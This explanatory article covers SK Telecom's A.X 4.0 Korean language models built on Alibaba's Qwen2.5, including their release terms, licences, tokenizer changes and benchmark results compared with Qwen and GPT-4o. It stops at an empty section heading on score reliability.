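# A.X 4.0: SK Telecom's Korean language model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5

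## What did SK Telecom release in July 2025, and on what terms?

A.X 4.0 (pronounced "A dot X") is a large language model for Korean and English from SK Telecom, a South Korean mobile operator. SK Telecom built it from Qwen2.5, a family of downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba, by giving it a new tokenizer and training it further on Korean text. On 3 July 2025, SK Telecom released the standard A.X 4.0, with 72 billion parameters, and A.X 4.0 Light, with 7 billion, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A third model, A.X 4.0 VL Light, which also accepts images as input, followed on 29 July. Anyone can download all three, but the standard model has a stricter licence than the other two.

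### SK Telecom, A.X and A.

SK Telecom is one of South Korea's three large telecom operators, all of which now call themselves AI companies, according to IEEE ComSoc's *South Korea's top 3 telcos reinvent themselves as "AI Companies"*. According to SK Telecom's *SKT 컨소시엄, 산학 전문가 연합으로 최고 수준 독자 AI 모델 도전* (2025), a press release of 4 August, the company began developing the A.X models in 2018. Most Koreans who have used an A.X model will have done so through A. ("A dot"), the company's assistant, which keeps a calendar, recommends music, looks up share prices and summarises phone calls. SK Telecom's *SKT 에이닷, 이제 사용자의 숨은 의도까지 이해한다* (2025), a press release from the same day, reports more than 10 million sign-ups for A. and about 8.1 million monthly users. That release was for version 4.0 of the assistant, a different product from the model A.X 4.0.

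In July 2026 SK Telecom released a later model in the series, A.X K2, which has 688 billion parameters. A light version of it now runs in A.

### Parameters, tokens and training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every token, or piece of text, that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A token is often part of a word. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The context length is the largest number of tokens the model can work with at one time.

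Who can run a model depends largely on how many parameters it has. The example code in SK Telecom's *A.X 4.0* (2025), the model card (description page) on Hugging Face, loads each parameter as a 16-bit number, or two bytes. At that precision, the standard model needs 144 gigabytes of memory before it processes any text, more than one 80-gigabyte data-centre chip can hold. A.X 4.0 Light needs about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a single good graphics card.

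Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a developer adjusts the parameters, θ, so that the model predicts a huge body of text as well as possible. The quantity to bring down is the loss:

L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to it given the tokens before it. The lower that probability, the more the token adds to the sum. Training from scratch means θ starts as random numbers. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, pretrained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens.

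Continued pretraining (SK Telecom writes "continual pre-training", or CPT) uses the same loss, but θ starts at the values produced by another developer's training, and the text is new. This saves a great deal of computing because the starting values already give the model most of its abilities, but the second developer also inherits the effects of training text it did not choose. After either kind of pretraining, developers normally train the model on examples of instructions and good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing it.

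A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters and run the model, even if the developer has not published the training data and code.

### The release of 3 July

SK Telecom aimed the release mainly at businesses. In its Korean press release that day, *SK텔레콤, 에이닷 엑스 4.0 지식형 모델 오픈소스로 공개* (2025), the company stressed that firms worried about leaks could install A.X 4.0 on their own servers ("on-premises") and keep their text in house. They could also build derived models on it, and researchers could study it. Kim Ji-won, head of the company's AI Model Lab, said the aims were to improve SK Telecom's own services and to make the model the best fit for Korean business. The company also said that A.X 4.0 needs about a third fewer tokens for Korean than OpenAI's GPT-4o and scores higher on two Korean tests.

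Once the weights are public, a firm with the right hardware can install the model without SK Telecom's help. The planned on-premises offer is therefore a service for a model that firms can download for free. The model card lists a contact address for business customers.

According to SK Telecom, the standard model can handle up to 131,072 tokens at once, eight times Light's limit of 16,384. A long contract or a day's meeting transcripts may fit into the standard model whole, while a user of Light would have to split them into parts.

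SK Telecom also reported that it had been using A.X 4.0 for A.'s call summaries since May 2025, and that it planned to use the model elsewhere in the SK Group, the conglomerate to which the company belongs. Use in a product is better evidence of usefulness than a demonstration would be, but the evidence is thin because the company did not give the number of calls, the error rate or which of the two model sizes it used. In a release eight days later, *SKT, 독자 구축 LLM 에이닷 엑스 3.1 선보여* (2025), the company said it had also used A.X 3.0 Light, an earlier model of its own, for the same summaries.

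A.X 4.0 may have first launched shortly before May. The model card for *A.X 4.0 VL Light*, SK Telecom's image-reading model, includes an example in which the model transcribes a picture of an older Korean description of A.X 4.0. The transcription gives the launch date as 30 April 2025, but it contains errors, such as "GPT-40" for GPT-4o, so the exact date may be wrong. Still, a launch for the company's own use at the end of April would fit with the model's use in call summaries in May and the public release of its weights in July.

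SK Telecom ran all of the continued pretraining on its own supercomputer, Titan, with its own data and no outside connection, and wrote that it had thereby secured "sovereignty" over the data. That description is reasonable for SK Telecom's stage of the training, but it does not cover the earlier stage, in which Alibaba produced the parameters that SK Telecom started from.

Asia Business Daily's English-language *SKT Open-Sources Korean-Language Specialized A.Dot LLM, "Available for Enterprise Use"* gives the model sizes as 7.2 billion and 700 million parameters, both a tenth of the correct figures. This is probably a translation error. Korean counts large numbers in units of 100 million (*eok*), so the 720 *eok* in the Korean text means 72 billion.

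### The image model came, the reasoning model did not

SK Telecom called the July models "knowledge-type" and promised two additions. One was a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and which would be better at mathematics and programming. SK Telecom said it would release this model before the end of the month. The other was an update that could handle images and text together.

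SK Telecom kept the second promise on 29 July, at least for the small size, by releasing A.X 4.0 VL Light. It built the model on A.X 4.0 Light and trained it further on images with text, much of it Korean. The model is meant for tasks such as reading business documents, tables and charts. Its average score on nine Korean image tests is 79.4, which SK Telecom compares with 73.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an Alibaba model more than four times as large.

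VL Light's lead over Alibaba's larger 32B model overstates its strength. Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter image model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, also scores slightly higher than the 32B model on the same nine tests, averaging 74.0. One reason is a Korean handwriting test on which the 32B model scores 60.1, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 85.0 and VL Light 84.3. VL Light leads Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is the same size, by about five points on average. That is a real gain, but SK Telecom put together some of the nine tests itself. VL Light scores lower than the 32B model on eight of the ten non-Korean image tests.

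Training the model to read images also seems to have made it worse at text tasks. VL Light scores 60.5 on KMMLU, a test built from Korean exam questions, compared with 64.15 for Light. On MATH, a set of competition problems in English, it scores 56.5, compared with 68.88 for Light. A company with no images to process is probably better off with Light.

SK Telecom did not release the reasoning model in July. On 29 July, Financial News' *SKT Unveils Multimodal and General Document Interpretation Technology* (2025) still described it as a model "to be announced in the future". (The English text says "inference model" because the same Korean word means both inference and reasoning.) SK Telecom's 4 August release listed the models it had published that year: the two A.X 4.0 models, two A.X 3.1 models trained from scratch, a text encoder and VL Light. None was a reasoning version of A.X 4.0. In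 August 2026, the company's "A.X 4" collection on Hugging Face held three items, which is the number expected if it contained only the standard model, Light and VL Light. SK Telecom seems to have dropped the plan or moved it to later models. SK Telecom's *A.X K2*, the model card for its 2026 model, describes a thinking mode.

### The two licences

SK Telecom's model card for the standard model lists the licence as "qwen" and links to a licence file. SK Telecom's *A.X-4.0-Light* puts Light under the Apache License 2.0, a widely used open-source licence, and VL Light has the same licence. This split follows Alibaba's for Qwen2.5, whose 72-billion-parameter model is under the company's own Qwen licence (Qwen, 2024) and whose 7-billion-parameter model is under Apache 2.0. Alibaba was still taking this approach in August 2026, when eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* reported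 that the company had attached limits only to the largest of its new models.

Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement 2024* (2024) is short and mostly generous. It lets anyone use, copy, change and pass on the model free of charge, for business as well as research. The conditions that matter for A.X 4.0 are these:

- A company that uses the model commercially in a product or service with more than 100 million monthly active users must ask Alibaba Cloud for a separate licence.
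- Whoever passes the model on, changed or not, must include the licence text, mark the files they changed and keep Alibaba's copyright notice.
- Whoever uses the model, or text that it has produced, to make or improve another AI model and then distributes that model must prominently display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in its documentation.
- The maker of a derived model owns it, as long as they keep to the agreement. They may add licence terms of their own for their changes, or for the derived model as a whole, under the same proviso.
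- Anyone who sues Alibaba or any other party, claiming that the model or its output infringes their intellectual property, loses all rights under the licence.
- Chinese law governs the agreement, and the courts of Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, have sole jurisdiction.

SK Telecom is also a user under this agreement because A.X 4.0 is a derived model. The company therefore owns what it made and must provide the attribution. The A.X 4.0 model card includes the sentence "Built on the open-source Qwen2.5 model", which conveys the same information as the required label in slightly different words.

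For a Korean company choosing between the two text models, the terms work out as follows.

| What the company does | With A.X 4.0 (Qwen licence) | With A.X 4.0 Light (Apache 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| A bank runs the model on its own servers for its staff | Free; no label, since the bank distributes nothing | Free |
| A software firm adapts the model to legal texts and sells copies | Allowed, with the licence text, marked changes, Alibaba's notice and the Qwen label | Allowed, with the licence text, marked changes and existing notices |
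| A start-up trains its own model on the model's answers and publishes it | Allowed, with the Qwen label | Allowed; no label |
| A games company uses the model in a service with 120 million monthly users | Needs a separate licence from Alibaba Cloud | Allowed |
| A newspaper that uses the model sues an AI company, claiming that Qwen copied its articles | Loses the right to use the model | Keeps it; only a patent suit would end rights, and only patent rights |

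The limit of 100 million users matters little to most of these companies. South Korea has about 52 million inhabitants, so a domestic service cannot reach it. A. itself had 8.1 million monthly users, about a twelfth of the limit. The clause could matter to a Korean games or messaging company with customers around the world. Such a company would have to apply to Alibaba Cloud, because SK Telecom cannot waive the condition.

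For an ordinary firm, the less conspicuous clauses matter more. A bank that installs A.X 4.0 to keep control of its data also accepts an agreement governed by Chinese law, with disputes heard in Hangzhou. It must also defend Alibaba against third-party claims arising from the bank's use of the model. These clauses don't give Alibaba access to the bank's data, and the bank may never notice them. But a cautious legal department could well prefer the weaker Light model because of them alone.

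### A conflicting statement on SK Telecom's own site

In *A.X LLM Series*, on its page for open-source projects, SK Telecom gives a single licence, Apache-2.0, for the whole series and calls the models "independently developed by SK Telecom". This licence conflicts with the model card for the 72-billion-parameter A.X 4.0.

The simplest explanation for the conflict is that someone wrote one summary for several models and did not check each. The same page has example code that loads the standard model from "SKT-AI/A.X-4.0-Standard", while the card gives the address as "skt/A.X-4.0". SK Telecom might instead have meant Apache 2.0 to cover only its part of the work, since the Qwen licence lets it put its own terms on a derived model. But Alibaba's conditions would still apply, and the page doesn't mention them. For anyone who wants to use the standard model, the card and licence file that accompany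 the weights are the better guide.

The same page later contradicts the phrase "independently developed" in its opening. Further down, SK Telecom describes the A.X 4 series as open-source models improved through continued pretraining, and reserves "from scratch" for the A.X 3 series. Its table of scores marks only A.X 3.1 as independently developed. The press release and the cards of both text models name Qwen2.5, so SK Telecom did not hide the Chinese base, but a reader who saw only the page's opening would be misled.

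### Open weights, not open source

SK Telecom called the release "open source" in its press release, and most reports repeated the term. It published the parameters, the tokenizer, instructions for running the models and tables of test scores, but not the training text or the code for the continued pretraining. There also appears to be no technical report, since the model card's citation entry for A.X 4.0 links back to the Hugging Face page. SK Telecom did publish a technical report for A.X K2.

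The fullest description of the training text is in that transcription example on the VL Light card. According to the transcribed text, SK Telecom used web pages, specialist books and synthetic data (model-written text), in a mix of 42% Korean, 51% English and 7% other languages and code. The description doesn't include the total amount of training text or a list of sources.

Alibaba Cloud's agreement has a special rule for companies with more than 100 million users. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not accept licences that discriminate against particular groups of users. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, lists the agreement as "Proprietary Free". Light's licence, Apache 2.0, is fully open source. But the Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI also requires the training code and enough detail about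 the data for a skilled person to build a similar system, and neither version comes with these. "Open weights" is accurate for both, and *Qwen2.5-72B*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's model database, uses the same label for Alibaba's original.

Outsiders can use the published files to check some of SK Telecom's claims, by counting how many tokens A.X 4.0 needs for a Korean text or rerunning the benchmarks. They can also train the model further. But they can't search the training text for questions from those benchmarks, or repeat the training to see which part of it produced the gains.

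## How was Qwen2.5 adapted to Korean, and how many tokens does that save?

SK Telecom claims that A.X 4.0 needs about a third fewer Korean tokens than GPT-4o. This is probably right for ordinary prose, but the company has worded the claim in two ways that don't agree, and no outsider seems to have published a direct count. The saving comes from the new tokenizer, which was only one part of the adaptation.

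### The five steps

Adapting a model to a new language and changing its tokenizer usually takes five steps. SK Telecom has confirmed using three of them for A.X 4.0.

| Step | Purpose | Basis for A.X 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Take an existing model's weights | Keeps most of what the model has learned | Confirmed: Qwen2.5 |
| Replace the tokenizer | Cuts Korean into fewer pieces | Confirmed: SK Telecom designed its own |
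| Make new embedding vectors | Gives each vocabulary entry its own numbers inside the model | Inferred: a new vocabulary requires it |
| Continue pretraining | Teaches the model the new tokens and more Korean | Confirmed: on the Titan supercomputer, with SK Telecom's own data |
| Tune for instructions | Makes the model answer requests | Inferred from how the model behaves |

Alibaba published Qwen2.5 both with and without instruction tuning, and SK Telecom doesn't specify which version it used. It seems to have kept the network's design, since A.X 4.0 Light has the same number of layers (28) and the same layer width as Qwen2.5-7B.

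### Why Korean takes more tokens

Most developers build a vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE). The method starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and goes through a large sample of writing:

1. Count how often each pair of neighbouring pieces occurs.
2. Join the most frequent pair into one new piece and add it to the vocabulary.
3. Repeat until the vocabulary is full.

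The finished tokenizer cuts any new text by making the same joins in the same order.

An English letter takes up one byte and a Korean syllable three, so "school" and the Korean word for it, 학교, are both six bytes long and take five joins to build. For 학교 (ED 95 99 EA B5 90), two joins produce the syllable 학, two more produce 교, and the fifth produces the whole word. But if the sample is mostly English and Chinese, the pairs inside "school" are far more frequent than those inside 학교, and the vocabulary may be full before the method gets to the last join for 학교. Korean grammar makes this worse because particles attach directly to nouns, as in 학교에 ("to school"), so one noun appears in many written forms.

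Han's *Token Analysis (AI/LLM)*, a page from a hobby project for a programming language with Korean keywords, lists token counts for GPT-4o. The model's tokenizer splits 함수 ("function") into two tokens and 아니면 ("else") into three, one per syllable, while the English words take one each. Some common Korean words, such as 동안 ("while"), have their own token.

Tokenizers use more tokens per word for scripts that are rare in their training text. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 4.29 tokens per word in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali, because little of its training text was in that script. The paper's own tokenizer uses 1.69.

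*Korean Penalty of Large Language Models Derived by the Tokenizer* (2024) expresses the disadvantage as a ratio:

Korean penalty = tokens for a Korean sentence ÷ tokens for an English sentence with the same meaning

A ratio of 1 means that Korean users have no disadvantage. A better Korean tokenizer lowers the number on top.

### A smaller vocabulary that suits Korean better

Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B have room for 152,064 vocabulary entries. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a later model, gives a vocabulary of 102,400 for the company's "previous model", which the reference list identifies as A.X 4.0. SK Telecom therefore cut the vocabulary by about a third.

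A larger vocabulary normally means fewer tokens, but the effect can be small. *A Corpus-Driven SentencePiece Unigram Tokenizer for Sindhi* (2026) found that going from 64,000 to 150,000 entries reduced the tokens per word by only 1.9%. The choice of entries can matter much more. *KorByte-128K*, a Korean tokenizer built by the developer dawncr0w, needs 17% fewer tokens for Korean than the tokenizer of Kanana-2, a model from the Korean company Kakao, although their vocabularies are the same size.

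SK Telecom probably removed vocabulary entries for Chinese and other languages to make room for Korean ones. If so, A.X 4.0 needs more tokens than Qwen2.5 for Chinese text, but the company has published no figures. For A.X K1, it enlarged the vocabulary to 163,840 entries, partly to cover Chinese, Japanese and Spanish as well.

The size of A.X 4.0 Light offers a way to check the smaller vocabulary. Each vocabulary entry has a row of numbers in two large matrices. The input matrix turns a token into numbers that the network can process, and the output matrix turns the network's result into a score for every possible next token. In Qwen2.5-7B each row has 3,584 numbers, so removing 49,664 entries saves

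49,664 × 3,584 × 2 ≈ 0.36 billion parameters.

The cut reduces Qwen2.5-7B from 7.62 billion parameters to 7.26 billion. kkh27, a Hugging Face user who trained a variant of Light, lists the same size for the model. In the 72-billion-parameter model, the rows are 8,192 numbers long, and the same cut removes about 0.81 billion parameters, or roughly 1%.

Outside evidence also suggests that the tokenizer is new. llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, identifies each tokenizer by a fingerprint of its output on a test text. *model : add skt/A.X-4.0 model vocabulary* added a separate fingerprint for A.X 4.0 and listed its tokenizer as BPE.

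SK Telecom may have designed the tokenizer for more than one model. A shared tokenizer would explain why the company also claims 33% fewer tokens than GPT-4o in its model card for *A.X 3.1 Light*, a model trained from scratch.

### New embedding vectors

A model receives text only as token numbers. If token 5,000 stands for one string in Qwen's vocabulary and another in SK Telecom's, Qwen's row of numbers for that token is wrong for the new string. dawncr0w warns that swapping a model's tokenizer without retraining or adapting the vocabulary will break the model.

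SK Telecom doesn't appear to have published how it set the new rows. A common method is to copy the old row wherever both vocabularies contain the same string. For a new string t, the developer has the old tokenizer cut it into pieces s₁, …, sₖ and starts from the average of their rows:

E_new(t) = (1/k) · [E_old(s₁) + … + E_old(sₖ)]

If the old tokenizer split 학교 into two syllables, the new token's vector would start as the average of the two syllables' vectors. This is only a rough guess at the word's meaning, and further training has to improve it. That training is a big part of the work for a small model like Light, where the two matrices hold about 0.73 billion parameters, a tenth of the total, compared with just over 2% in the standard model.

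Another option is to keep the old vocabulary and add to it. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a test of 64,000 extra entries for Indian languages. The added entries reduced the token count more than the tokenizer the developers finally used, but the developers dropped them because they required a second embedding matrix and worsened results for one language. SK Telecom replaced the vocabulary instead, which avoided making the model larger but required rebuilding more of the existing model.

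### Continued pretraining and forgetting

Next, SK Telecom trained the model on large amounts of text split by the new tokenizer. This training made the new rows useful and taught the model Korean facts and usage that Alibaba's training text covered thinly. A better tokenizer also makes training more efficient, because the same number of tokens covers more Korean.

The main danger of training on new text is that the model forgets older skills. Training changes the same parameters that hold those skills, and the loss measures only how well the model predicts the new text. If that text contains no programs, the loss doesn't penalize changes that make the model worse at programming. A new tokenizer adds to the risk because it may split even familiar English words differently.

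Developers usually limit forgetting by changing the parameters in small steps and by mixing in text similar to the original training data. About half of the mix reported for A.X 4.0 was English, so the model should have retained its English ability fairly well. Programming and Chinese were the most likely to suffer, because code and all the other languages together made up only 7%. A.X 4.0 does score slightly below Qwen2.5-72B on three programming tests in SK Telecom's own table.

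### Tuning for instructions

SK Telecom has published almost nothing about the last step, but the examples in its model card make it fairly clear that it did some tuning. In one, a user asks in casual Korean for the staff price of something that costs 57,600 won. The model asks how large the discount is. When the user answers 15%, the model calls a calculator function with the right two numbers and reports the price, 48,960 won. A model that had only been pretrained on plain text would be unlikely to do this reliably.

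It is less clear how much of this behaviour comes from SK Telecom. If the company started from Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, some of the behaviour may have survived the continued pretraining.

### Two versions of the 33% claim

In the model card, SK Telecom claims that A.X 4.0 uses about 33% fewer tokens than GPT-4o for the same Korean input. In a Korean press release the same day, it claimed about 33% higher token efficiency, based on an internal test. These amounts differ if efficiency means text per token, because a 33% gain would then reduce the number of tokens by only about 25% (1 ÷ 1.33 ≈ 0.75).

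For a Korean text that takes 1,000 tokens with GPT-4o, the two versions work out as follows.

| | "33% fewer tokens" | "33% higher efficiency" |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with A.X 4.0 | 667 | 752 |
| Tokens saved | 33% | 25% |
| Text per token, compared with GPT-4o | 1.5 times | 1.33 times |
| Korean text that fits into A.X 4.0's context, in GPT-4o tokens | about 197,000 | about 174,000 |

SK Telecom most likely meant 33% fewer tokens. It wrote in an older description, transcribed on the VL Light card, that GPT-4o uses about 1.5 times as many tokens as A.X 4.0, which matches the first column. The press office probably changed "fewer tokens" to "higher efficiency" without noticing that the percentage should change too.

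Figures for Qwen's tokenizer also support this reading. The VL Light card has a claim of about 41% fewer Korean text tokens than Qwen2.5-VL. To compare that with GPT-4o, one needs to know how Qwen and OpenAI differ on Korean:

- In the *A.X K1 Technical Report*, the tokenizer of Qwen3, which is practically the same as that of Qwen2.5, needs about 12% more tokens than OpenAI's for general Korean text. A text of 1,000 GPT-4o tokens would then take 1,116 with Qwen, and 41% less than that is 658.
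- In Wizwand's *Tokenizer compression on C4 ko* (2026), a comparison on Korean web pages, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, whose tokenizer is nearly the same as GPT-4o's, fits 1.72 characters into a token and Qwen3 fits 1.47. Qwen would need 1,170 tokens, and 41% less is 690.

Both results are closer to 667 than to 752. But they depend on SK Telecom's own figure of 41%, so they show only that the company's claims are consistent with each other. A 41% saving is at least plausible for this kind of change, because the tokenizer in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* needs 38.6% fewer tokens per word than the original model's, averaged over eight Indian languages.

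SK Telecom's most detailed published measurements are for the later A.X K1 tokenizer. The numbers below are average tokens per sample.

| Text | A.X K1 | OpenAI (GPT-4o) | Qwen3 | A.X K1 compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, general | 527 | 812 | 906 | 35% fewer |
| Korean, mathematics | 813 | 1,174 | 1,298 | 31% fewer |
| Korean, reasoning | 5,520 | 7,273 | 7,890 | 24% fewer |
| English, general | 792 | 769 | 795 | 3% more |
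| Code | 1,693 | 1,681 | 1,694 | 1% more |

A.X K1 has a larger vocabulary than A.X 4.0, so these results don't carry over exactly. They still make a saving of about a third on general Korean text believable, and they suggest a smaller saving on other kinds of text. Korean reasoning samples probably contain many numbers, formulas and English terms, which OpenAI's tokenizer already handles well. A company whose documents are half in English would probably save much less than 33%.

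### What fewer tokens change

Length limits are counted in tokens, so a model that needs fewer tokens for Korean can take in more Korean text at once. This matters most for Light, which has a limit of 16,384 tokens. If its tokenizer uses a third fewer tokens than GPT-4o's, that limit holds as much Korean text as about 24,600 GPT-4o tokens.

Using fewer tokens also makes answers faster. An answer of 667 tokens takes about a third less time than one of 1,000 on the same model and hardware. The token savings alone don't show whether A.X 4.0 is faster than GPT-4o, because OpenAI runs a different model on different machines.

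A firm that wants to run a model on its own servers can't choose GPT-4o, because OpenAI doesn't offer its weights for download, but it could install Qwen2.5-72B. By SK Telecom's count, A.X 4.0 uses about 41% fewer tokens than Qwen2.5-72B for Korean text, a larger saving than against GPT-4o. One benefit is lower memory use. A model of this design stores about 0.33 megabytes of intermediate results for each token in its context. A set of Korean contracts that takes 100,000 tokens in Qwen2.5-72B therefore needs about 33 gigabytes on top of the weights. In A.X 4.0, the same contracts would take about 59,000 tokens and need about 19 gigabytes.

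According to the older description, processing costs are about 34% lower, but where a provider charges by the token, this is true only if the price per token stays the same. If A.X 4.0 needs two-thirds as many tokens as GPT-4o, a Korean user would pay more only if its price per token were over one and a half times GPT-4o's.

Fewer tokens don't make the answers better. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) compared 24 tokenizers in 15 languages and found that no measure of the tokenizer alone predicted how well models did on English benchmarks. The link could be stronger in Korean, but SK Telecom hasn't published the test needed to find out, which would train Qwen2.5 on the same text with its original tokenizer and compare the two models.

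## How much better is A.X 4.0 at Korean, and what did it lose?

By SK Telecom's own scores, A.X 4.0 does much better than Qwen2.5-72B on questions about Korea and slightly worse at programming, English mathematics and tool use. The Korean gain is probably real, but nobody outside the company seems to have rerun the tests. The case for A.X 4.0 Light is weaker, because Alibaba's newer Qwen3-8B was already available and does about as well on Korean exam questions.

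### What the Korean tests ask

KMMLU, named after a similar English test called MMLU, has 35,030 multiple-choice questions in 45 subjects. They come from Korean exams for the civil service, professional certificates and university entrance, and range from high school to expert level. Many of the questions are about engineering or science that is the same everywhere, so *KMMLU* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, also gives scores for a subset that is specific to Korea. SK Telecom gives only the overall score.

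KMMLU-Pro is a harder test related to KMMLU, made by LG AI Research, which develops rival models. Its 2,822 questions come from the licensing exams for 14 professions, including those for lawyers, tax accountants, pharmacists and physicians (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*).

CLIcK covers Korean language and culture. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, print a sample from their Korean question set, which they drew from CLIcK. It asks which of these was not among the four major holidays of the Joseon dynasty:

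- A. Dano
- B. Chilseok
- C. Hansik
- D. Chuseok

The answer is B. A model is unlikely to work this out by reasoning. It has to have learned it from text about Korea.

SK Telecom's model card opens with two results in which A.X 4.0 beats GPT-4o, 78.3 to 72.5 on KMMLU and 83.5 to 80.2 on CLIcK. But A.X 4.0 started with Qwen2.5-72B's abilities, so we have to compare those two models to see what SK Telecom added.

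### What changed from Qwen2.5-72B

| Test | Subject | Qwen2.5-72B | A.X 4.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU | Korean exams | 66.44 | 78.32 | +11.88 |
| KMMLU-Pro | Korean professional licences | 56.27 | 72.43 | +16.16 |
| CLIcK | Korean language and culture | 72.59 | 83.51 | +10.92 |
| HRM8K | Mathematics in Korean | 46.37 | 48.55 | +2.18 |
| MMLU | Knowledge, in English | 85.70 | 86.62 | +0.92 |
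| MT-Bench | Conversation, in English | 93.50 | 83.25 | −10.25 |
| MATH | Competition problems, in English | 77.00 | 74.28 | −2.72 |
| HumanEval+ | Programming | 81.71 | 79.27 | −2.44 |
| FunctionChatBench | Tool use | 88.30 | 85.96 | −2.34 |

A.X 4.0 gets about 22% of KMMLU questions wrong, compared with about 34% for Qwen2.5-72B, a reduction of roughly a third. English knowledge hardly changed, so the Korean gain didn't come from a general improvement. Two other Korean benchmarks improved much less, HRM8K by only two points and Ko-IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions in Korean, by less than one. SK Telecom mostly added knowledge, as one would expect from continued pretraining on Korean text.

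A gain of this size is not unusual. *Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study* (2025), from the Korean company Moreh, describes a model made by enlarging Meta's Llama 3 70B and training it on 194 billion tokens, about 90% of them Korean. It scores 64.74 on KMMLU, compared with 54.5 for Meta's instruction-tuned version. The two projects differ in many ways, but both improved on a foreign model of about 70 billion parameters by 10 to 12 points.

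The fall on MT-Bench looks like the largest loss, but it is also the least certain. Another language model grades the answers in MT-Bench, so scores depend on the grader. Qwen2.5-72B's score of 93.50 is five points higher than GPT-4o's in the same table and seven higher than that of Qwen3-235B, Alibaba's much larger successor. The 93.50 also matches the 9.35 out of 10 that Alibaba published for Qwen2.5-72B in 2024, so SK Telecom may have copied that figure. If so, a different grader could explain much of A.X 4.0's apparent loss. On Ko-MT-Bench, the Korean version, A.X 4.0 gained four points.

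The other losses are small. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so a drop of 2.44 points means A.X 4.0 solved four fewer. That could be chance, but it also scores lower on the two other programming tests, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench, and on MATH and tool use, which suggests mild forgetting. A company that wants a model mainly for programming would do slightly better with the original Qwen2.5-72B.

### Where it loses to GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B

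A.X 4.0 beats GPT-4o on 11 of the 18 tests in SK Telecom's table, including all five on Korean knowledge and language. It loses on the other seven:

- English knowledge (MMLU), 86.62 to 88.70
- conversation, in both Korean (86.69 to 88.44) and English (83.25 to 88.19)
- all three programming tests, with the widest gap on HumanEval+, 79.27 to 86.00
- tool use, 85.96 to 95.70

The tool-use result matters for businesses that want a model to look up orders or make bookings. The Korean conversation result is awkward for a model whose selling point is Korean. A.X 4.0 has more Korean facts than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's answers to open-ended Korean requests got better grades.

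Against Qwen3-235B with its reasoning mode off, A.X 4.0 again wins 11 tests and ties one. It loses on MMLU, both conversation tests, Korean mathematics (48.55 to 54.52), LiveCodeBench (26.07 to 33.09) and LiveBench, a mixed test with frequently updated questions (52.30 to 64.50). Reasoning would probably have raised Qwen3's scores. When Hong and colleagues turned it on, Qwen3's KMMLU-Pro score rose from 62.12 to 68.22, still below the 72.43 SK Telecom reports for A.X 4.0.

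GPT-4o was more than a year old by July 2025, and SK Telecom could have chosen a stronger rival for comparison. In Hong and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's newer GPT-4.1 scored 72.99 on KMMLU-Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 74.52, both slightly above A.X 4.0. But a firm that needed to keep its data in house couldn't install either of them, and A.X 4.0's score was very high for a model it could install. The best open-weight model in the same tests, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, scored 71.33.

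### Light and the problem of an older base

Light gained more evenly than the standard model. SK Telecom reports higher scores than Qwen2.5-7B on 15 of 16 tests and a slightly lower one on MBPP+. Its table also includes Qwen3-8B, again with reasoning off.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | A.X 4.0 Light | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU | 49.56 | 64.15 | 63.53 |
| KMMLU-Pro | 38.87 | 50.28 | 50.71 |
| CLIcK | 60.56 | 68.05 | 62.71 |
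| Ko-MT-Bench | 61.31 | 79.50 | 64.06 |
| MMLU | 75.40 | 75.43 | 82.89 |
| HRM8K | 35.13 | 40.12 | 52.50 |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.62 | 18.03 | 23.93 |

Alibaba released Qwen3 at the end of April 2025, two months before SK Telecom published Light. On KMMLU, Alibaba's general progress added 14.0 points and SK Telecom's Korean training added 14.6. Qwen3-8B also improved substantially in English knowledge and Korean mathematics, where Light scored close to its base model.

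This is a basic risk of adapting someone else's model, because the work takes months and the developer may publish a better base in the meantime. SK Telecom could hardly have avoided it, since A.X 4.0 seems to have been ready for internal use when Qwen3 came out. The standard model also had no direct replacement for its base. Qwen3's largest model of the same type had 32 billion parameters, and its 235-billion-parameter model needs about three times as much memory as A.X 4.0.

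Light still leads Qwen3-8B by five points on CLIcK and by almost four on KoBALT, a difficult test of Korean linguistics, and it needs far fewer tokens for Korean. Its 15-point lead in Korean conversation would matter most to users, but the test setup may have put Qwen3-8B at a disadvantage. Qwen3-8B also does surprisingly badly in English conversation, scoring 65.69 against 79.37 for the older Qwen2.5-7B.

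Light also beats two Korean-made models of similar size, LG's EXAONE-3.5-7.8B (53.76) and Kakao's Kanana-1.5-8B (48.28), by more than ten points on KMMLU. EXAONE is slightly ahead of Light in Korean conversation. In July 2025, Light was a reasonable choice for short answers about Korean culture or everyday Korean chat, but Qwen3-8B was better for mathematics or programming.

### How far the scores can be trusted

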